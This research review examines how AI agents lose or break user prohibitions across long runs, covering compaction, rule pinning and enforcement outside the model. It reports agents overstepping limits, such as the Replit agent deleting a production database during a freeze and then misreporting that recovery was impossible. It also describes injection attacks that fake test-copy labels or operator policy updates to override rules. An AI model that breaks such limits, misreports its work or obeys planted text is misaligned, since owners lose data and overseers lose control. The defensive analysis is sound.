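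The link to training is also untested. Chen and colleagues didn't compare models trained with different rewards, and the large differences between models suggest that training for coding tasks doesn't always produce the same persistence. The new tool and its instructions changed most models' behaviour without retraining, so any habit that training creates is easy to influence. Adding urgency to the system message, another way to push an agent towards finishing, made only a modest difference in the Tencent experiment on lost rules.

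The researchers added a monitor to the harness for one model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rarely used the tool for asking a human. When recent errors matched the pattern of a persistent problem, the monitor prompted the agent to review what it could still do and offered it a partly completed request for help. On 102 new tasks, the share of runs with an accepted request rose from 16.3 to 42.5 per cent. After a request, the harness removed the barrier, and the share of runs with a successful repair rose from 7.6 to 21.8 per cent. The errors were already in the agent's context, so it may have been treating each one as a separate fault, but the partly completed request may also have helped.

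### What does "test environment" permit?

To a programmer, debug mode usually means that a program displays extra information and perhaps skips some checks. A test environment is a copy of a system that people can break without consequences. Models have presumably learned these associations from their training text. An agent that believes it is working on a test database may infer that a restart will harm nobody and that the engineer's rule applied only to the real database, even if its command will reach the real one.

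An attacker can imitate such a label in a support ticket or on a web page. The planted text only has to make the agent believe that the live system is a test copy or that maintenance has suspended the normal rules. It needn't order a restart or claim that anyone approved one. Rashidi's experiment gives some reason to think this could work, since planted text that assigned the agent a new role succeeded far more often than a plain request, but Rashidi didn't test such labels.

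*Trust Over Fear* (WUJI, 2026) tested whether the wording of the system prompt changes how an agent debugs. Claude Sonnet 4 received six bugs to fix and three modules to review, all from one codebase. The tasks stayed the same while the system prompt varied. One version had no added text, another expressed trust in the agent and taught it a five-step debugging method, and a third threatened to replace it. The table gives totals for all nine tasks, averaged over five runs.

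| | No added text | Trust and a method | Threats |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Investigation steps | 27.6 | 48.0 | 30.8 |
| Problems found that the task described | 30.4 | 34.8 | 31.4 |
| Other problems found | 38.6 | 48.2 | 42.4 |

The trusting prompt made the agent investigate further, while the threats had no statistically significant effect. The experiment didn't separate the trust from the debugging method, so the improvement may have come from the method. The prompt's designer also chose the tasks and, in an earlier trial, decided which problems counted as hidden. The paper reports 51 hidden problems in that trial out of a total of 33, which is impossible if the total includes the hidden problems, as the paper says it does. More importantly, WUJI measured how much the agent investigated, not whether it did anything forbidden, and an agent that reads twice as many files may be no more likely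 to restart a database.

### The Replit deletion

The best-known case of an agent confusing development with production, at least in its effects, is from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted his production database even though he had declared a freeze on changes, then told him that the data could not be restored. In posts quoted by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the rollback did work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually.

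Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded that an agent "in development" had deleted production data, which he called unacceptable. The company began separating development and production databases automatically and worked on a planning-only mode, in which users could discuss changes without risking live code. His response suggests that the immediate problem was access. The agent's commands could reach live data from a setting meant for development, whatever the agent understood about the freeze.

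It is much less clear why the agent issued the command. According to Tom's Hardware, it later wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", and Wang and colleagues quote its statement that it had acted without permission during a freeze. A model generated these explanations after the event, so they are poor evidence of what caused the deletion, particularly as the agent had just been wrong about the rollback. NDTV reports that Masad promised a postmortem to find out exactly what had happened. None of these accounts establishes whether the agent had lost the freeze instruction, misread it or put its task first.

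### When going further is what the user wants

An agent that stopped at every denied permission would be safer in some cases but useless in many others. In Davidovich's tests, the strict policy blocked the benchmark's own solution to 32 of the 82 solvable tasks, but the researchers found another solution to each that obeyed the policy. An agent that gave up at the first denial would have failed those tasks unnecessarily. Persisting was pointless on the seven tasks that the policy made impossible, but the agent couldn't necessarily have told from the first error message which kind of task it had.

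ImpasseBench also found agents that stopped too soon. In tests where the sandbox was set to recover after rejecting two calls, agents with a tool for asking a human ended ten runs by requesting help without making the repair. Nine of these runs were by GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1 to 63.7 per cent when it had the tool. For persistent barriers, a language model judged that 74.1 per cent of the requests gave the recipient enough information to act. Most of the rest did not explain what the agent had already done or checked.

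Users can also find questions irritating. In some of the constraint violations that Tang's team recorded, the agent kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told it not to.

Whether an agent should ask depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose it believes with probability *p* that the user would approve an action. If an unwanted action would cost *h* and a question costs *c*, asking is worthwhile when

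$$(1-p)\,h>c$$

If a question takes five minutes of the engineer's time and an unwanted change would take eight hours to repair, the agent should ask unless it is about 99 per cent sure she would approve. It can read one more log when it is much less sure, because doing so does almost no harm if she didn't want it. This reasoning applies only where the user hasn't already decided, so it doesn't apply to restarts, which the engineer has already decided about.

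A good troubleshooting agent would therefore read widely but change little. The studies of real sessions don't show how often debugging agents do this, because they don't separate debugging from other work.

### An experiment that changes only the label

None of these studies keeps an agent's task and permissions fixed while changing only whether the work is described as debugging, so the evidence that debugging itself widens what agents do is indirect. The evidence is stronger for the narrower claims that agents keep looking for a way past obstacles and that they sometimes read more permission into a request than the user intended.

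To test this directly, researchers could ask the agent to bring the slow checkout page's loading time below a set limit. Half of the requests would describe the task as debugging a fault, and the other half as making a planned improvement. Everything else would be the same, including the logs, tools, permissions, urgency and the engineer's rule about restarts. Restarting the simulated database would have to be possible and helpful, but the agent would also need an acceptable way to finish without a restart.

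The researchers would repeat this in *n* different scenarios and calculate the average effect of the label:

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[P_i(V\mid\text{debugging})-P_i(V\mid\text{planned work})\big]$$

Here *V* means the agent carried out the forbidden action, and $P_i$ is the probability of *V* in scenario *i*. Each label would need several wordings, because a single pair of sentences might also differ in tone or in how much work they imply. The researchers should record what the agent read, what it changed, when it asked for help and whether it finished the task. Otherwise they could mistake a more thorough investigation for overreach, or count an agent as safe because it had given up.

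The same experiment could test the proposed causes separately. In half of the runs, a denied command would return only an error, and in the other half it would return a message naming the limit and the person who could lift it. Half of the agents would be told that a justified request for help counts as success. Half of the runs could also include a claim that the database is only a test copy, sometimes in the engineer's message and sometimes in a stranger's ticket, to test whether the claim affects agents as much when it comes from a stranger.

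The test would need about 690 independent runs with each label, ideally spread over many scenarios, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in violations from 10 to 15 per cent.

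## How can a prohibition be kept in force through a long run?

The engineer's rule must still be in force when the assistant decides whether to restart the database, which may be 200 tool calls after she stated it. By then the rule may have less influence on the assistant, a summary may have dropped it, or the assistant may break it even though it can still recall it. Most remedies address only some of these failures.

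| Remedy | The rule loses influence | A summary drops the rule | The agent knows the rule and breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restating the rule | Probably helps | Helps if someone kept a copy | Sometimes helps |
| Putting it in the system message | Little help | Works if the harness keeps that message | Little help |
| Pinning it | Helps just after compaction | Works if the harness recognised the rule | Little help |
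| Removing old tool results instead of summarising | Helps a little | Works for rules in user messages | Little help |
| Blocking the action in software | Works | Works | Works, if software can check the rule |

### Restating the rule

Gamage recommends restating prohibitions before the Safe Turn Depth, the turn at which compliance drops to 50 per cent. For Qwen 3.5 this means at least every 7 turns, and for Mistral Large 3 at least every 10. Gamage claims in the abstract that this restores compliance, but none of the 4,416 trials tested it. The intervals are also too long for a rule that matters, since the model would already be breaking it about half the time when the reminder came.

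Gamage also suggests a token budget, about 15,000 tokens for Mistral, after which the harness would end the session or reset the context. The operations assistant could reach that limit by reading a few log files, and a reset would delete the engineer's rule unless the harness carried it over.

Other experiments give better support for restating the rule. In *SEQUOR*, compliance recovered each time a new rule was stated. In the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, repeating the lost condition after compaction prevented more than half of the unapproved deletions. A reminder therefore helps, but an agent can still break a rule it has just read.

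Repeating a rule also gives it more chances to survive the next summary. Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept more constraints when users had repeated them, although the benefit levelled off after about 30 turns. Adding a 50-token rule before every tenth call in a run of 300 calls would use only 1,500 tokens.

### Pinning, step by step

Pinning protects a rule in one of the engineer's ordinary messages much as the harness already protects the system message. Chen describes a method that would work like this for her rule:

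1. The harness copies the rule word for word into a buffer outside the history.
2. When the history reaches the threshold, a model summarises it as usual.
3. The harness builds the new context from the system message *S*, the pinned rule *p* and the summary *m*, giving (*S*, *p*, *m*).
4. It checks that the new context still implies the rule.
5. At every later compaction it inserts the rule from the buffer again, so a mistake in one summary can't carry over into the next copy of the rule.

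None of the seven models in Chen's main experiment broke a pinned rule after compaction, with or without planted text meant to get the rule deleted. Pinning also prevented every violation in a larger test on five models, where the upper bound of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the violation rate was 1.4 per cent. The pinned text averaged about 47 tokens, less than 0.5 per cent of a 10,000-token history.

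Chen compared pinning with other defences on three models and five organisational rules. The table gives violation rates per run.

| Defence | Ordinary compaction | Compaction with planted text |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 40% | 42% |
| Marking outside text as untrusted | 43% | 45% |
| Rule in the system message | 0% | 0% |
| Pinning | 0% | 0% |

Marking outside text as untrusted didn't help because it can't restore a rule that the summary has dropped. Pinning the rule didn't make the agents too cautious. With the rule pinned, they completed 99 per cent of permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague inside the company, compared with 90 per cent when the rule was in the full history.

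### Where simple pinning fails

Chen then tried to defeat pinning, running each test 60 times. Violations stayed at zero when the harness pinned the relevant rule among 15 others. They reached only 2 per cent when a tool result contained a claim that the policy no longer applied and the harness then summarised that result.

The attack that worked imitated a policy update from the operator in the recent part of the context, which the harness had not summarised, and raised violations from zero to 17 per cent. When Chen labelled the rule as coming from the operator and not open to change by later text, the rate was 10 per cent. This drop, from about ten runs to six, could easily be chance.

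Chen argues that a model can't reliably recognise a genuine update while the operator's authority exists only as text in its context. The operator would need a separate channel that text in the context can't imitate. For example, the harness could accept changes to pinned rules only through a settings page that requires a login.

Pinning may also do little about dilution. Chen tested short histories, and a pinned rule could have less effect as the context fills up again, as happened to constraints in the long histories that Wang and colleagues tested. The harness could reduce this risk by repeating the pinned rule near the end of the context before each action.

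### Which sentences are rules?

The harness can pin a rule only if something has identified it as a rule. Chen's method requires a rule that the harness can quote, so it doesn't cover rules that users only imply. To find constraints in real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues told a model to list only conditions that the user had stated explicitly, that were specific enough to follow or break, and that still applied. "Don't restart the database without asking me" would qualify, but "Be careful with the database" probably wouldn't, although the engineer might mean the same thing by it.

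Wang and colleagues tested a separate step for extracting constraints. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads the user's messages one at a time and adds any constraint it finds to a registry, which the harness appends to each summary. The table shows averages across several compaction methods. The last two columns give the share of two-option questions on which a model chose the answer that followed the constraint, so random guessing would score 50 per cent.

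| Type of history | Constraints in the summary | Constraints in the registry | Compliance, summary only | Compliance, with registry |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

Asking the summarising model to look out for constraints was less effective, keeping fewer than 40 per cent of them in chat histories. The separate step probably works better because the small model judges one message at a time. But the researchers wrote the 15 constraints themselves, and real users' instructions may be harder to recognise. Even in this test, the registry missed 5 to 10 per cent of constraints, which pinning can't protect.

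The extractor would also miss a rule in a policy file that the agent opens with a tool, which is where Gamage put all eight rules. If the extractor read tool results as well, an attacker could plant false rules for the harness to pin. Shah and Kathrotia therefore recommend extracting constraints from trusted user messages before any outside text enters the context.

### When the rules don't fit

*Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes a more elaborate form of pinning, called ControlCapsule in the current version of the paper and SafeContext by Chen. It addresses rules that are weakened as well as rules that disappear. For example, a summary might replace a ban on deleting release files without a successful check with advice to clean up when appropriate. ControlCapsule stores each rule as a structured record of the agent, action, object and condition, so that ordinary software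 can compare it with a proposed tool call.

ControlCapsule also reserves space in the context for rules. Before each model call, it checks that every applicable rule fits, and if one doesn't, the harness stops rather than continue without it. In 48 tests where rules competed for limited space, pinning without this check continued with rules missing in 25. With the check, it stopped in all 25. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that the full design works better than simple pinning with the same check.

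In another experiment, Santos-Grueiro replayed recorded runs from two agent frameworks with artificially small context limits. Rules in protected positions always survived. The frameworks dropped or weakened rules placed in early task messages, or kept them only by exceeding the limit. The original runs had used at most 11 per cent of the available space, so the experiment doesn't show how often real agents lose rules.

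Agents proposed no forbidden actions in Santos-Grueiro's 90 trials, including some where the rule was missing or damaged. These trials ended with a neutral request, such as finishing a repository clean-up, whereas Chen's always ended with a request for the forbidden action. Pinning should therefore prevent the most harm where an agent's ordinary work often gives it a reason to break the rule.

### Shortening the history without a summary

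A harness can also make room by deleting material selectively, without having a model rewrite it. *Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) describes a method called structured eviction, in which the agent labels each stretch of its work as exploration or action. When the context gets too long, ordinary software removes old material in a fixed order, starting with finished actions because their effects are usually already saved in files. The software never removes the system prompt or a user's message, so the engineer's rule would stay in the context word for word.

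With this method and a limit of 80,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 worked through 89 tasks in a single session that used 80 million tokens. It solved 68.25 per cent of them, almost the same as the 68.40 per cent it solved with a new session for each task. Semenov and Dorofeev did not measure whether agents followed rules. The software can remove a rule that the agent read in a file. The limit of 80,000 tokens is also still more than five times Gamage's budget for Mistral.

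Lindenbauer and colleagues (2025) tested the simpler method of replacing old tool results with placeholders. Shah and Kathrotia report that this was cheaper than summarising. The method frees only the space that tool results occupied, so a very long run may still need a summary. An agent can usually reload a removed log if it needs it, but it can't recover a removed screenshot if the page has since changed.

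If a harness has to summarise, it is unclear whether doing so earlier helps to preserve a prohibition. Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept up to about 90 per cent of constraints in tool-use histories of 10,000 tokens, far more than in histories of 100,000. But a harness that summarises every 10,000 tokens does so ten times as often as one that summarises every 100,000. If each summary independently kept a rule with probability 0.9, the rule would survive ten summaries only 35 per cent of the time ($0.9^{10}$).

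### What agent products preserve

The documented guarantees mostly cover the system message, as with Codex and Anthropic's compaction service. For example, Microsoft's Agent Framework preserves system messages during compaction, according to documentation that Chen cites.

But keeping a rule in the context doesn't enforce it. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of instruction files for agents, in which 84 to 96 per cent of the security rules had no matching control in the harness. They also cite an audit of three agent frameworks. All three could limit which tools an agent sees, but none checked the details of individual calls by default. A developer could remove the email tool, for example, but would have to write extra code to restrict the recipients.

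### Enforcing a rule outside the model

If the harness holds every restart command until the engineer approves it, the assistant can't run one on its own, even if it has lost her rule or ignores it. *SAFEHARNESS*, by Xu and colleagues, applies this idea to the robot arm that often hit an obstacle despite a rule in its prompt. Its tools keep the obstacle's position outside the conversation.

Before each movement, an image model draws boxes around the target and the obstacle, and the agent proposes a route. Ordinary software rejects the route if the gripper, or an object it is holding, would pass within 12 centimetres of the obstacle or less than 5 centimetres above it, and the agent must then propose another. Separate software chooses how to grasp or release an object that is close to the obstacle. The table gives results for GPT-6 Astra over 320 simulated attempts in each condition.

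| Outcome | Without the safety tools | With the safety tools |
|---|---:|---:|
| Avoided moving the obstacle | 34.4% | 91.9% |
| Completed the task | 50.0% | 81.2% |
| Did both | 18.8% | 78.1% |

Without the safety tools, GPT-5.5 scored 43.8 per cent on avoiding the obstacle. This was better than Astra, but a newer model was no substitute for the tools. The tools also helped the agent plan its route, which is probably why it completed more tasks, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of enforcement. Xu and colleagues also didn't vary the length of the context, although the check doesn't take the conversation as input, so a longer conversation can't stop it from applying the rule.

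Even with the tools, the robot moved the obstacle in about 8 per cent of attempts. The software works from an approximate measurement of the scene, and an accurate rule can't correct a wrong measurement. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) expresses this limit as

$$\Pr(U)\le \Pr(\hat c\ne c)+\Pr(U\mid \hat c=c)$$

Here *U* means that the check allows an unsafe action, *c* is the true situation and $\hat c$ is the description of it that the check uses. Perfect decision rules reduce the last term to zero but do not reduce the term before it. If the company's records list the production database as a test copy, a check that relies on those records will allow the restart.

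The next table applies this to five possible rules, of which Chen tested the second and third.

| Rule | Possible check | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| No restart without approval | Hold the restart command | Another command with the same effect |
| No purchase above $100 | Compare the price with the limit | One purchase split into several |
| No email outside the company | Check the recipient's address | An internal address that forwards mail |
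| No customer data in reports | Search for names and account numbers | A description that identifies someone |
| Do not alarm the customer | Have a person review the message | Whatever the reviewer overlooks |

The company can close some of these gaps by applying the limit closer to the database. If the assistant's account has no permission to restart the database or the machine that hosts it, a restart command will fail however it is worded.

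### Rules that change

Suppose the engineer approves one database restart in the afternoon. If the harness has pinned only her original rule, the assistant may refuse to do it. If the harness deletes the rule, the assistant may restart the database again in the evening. Her approval therefore needs a limit, such as one restart within the next hour.

Shah and Kathrotia warn that an agent can reuse a single approval when it retries a step or resumes after a crash. They recommend storing approvals outside the prompt and counting each use. They also cite a method for recording which permissions depend on which part of the user's request, so that a change to one part cancels only the permissions that depend on it. In tests with three models, this method made actions safer and helped agents complete more tasks.

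Rules can also conflict. A manager might require the assistant to restore the checkout page within ten minutes, when only a prohibited restart would be fast enough. Pinning both rules keeps them in the context but doesn't settle which one takes priority. Someone has to decide that in advance, or the harness has to pause the run until a person decides.

The meaning of "Do not alarm the customer" depends on the message and the person reading it. A second model could judge each draft, but it could make mistakes or follow planted instructions. For an important message, the company could have the assistant write the draft and an employee send it.
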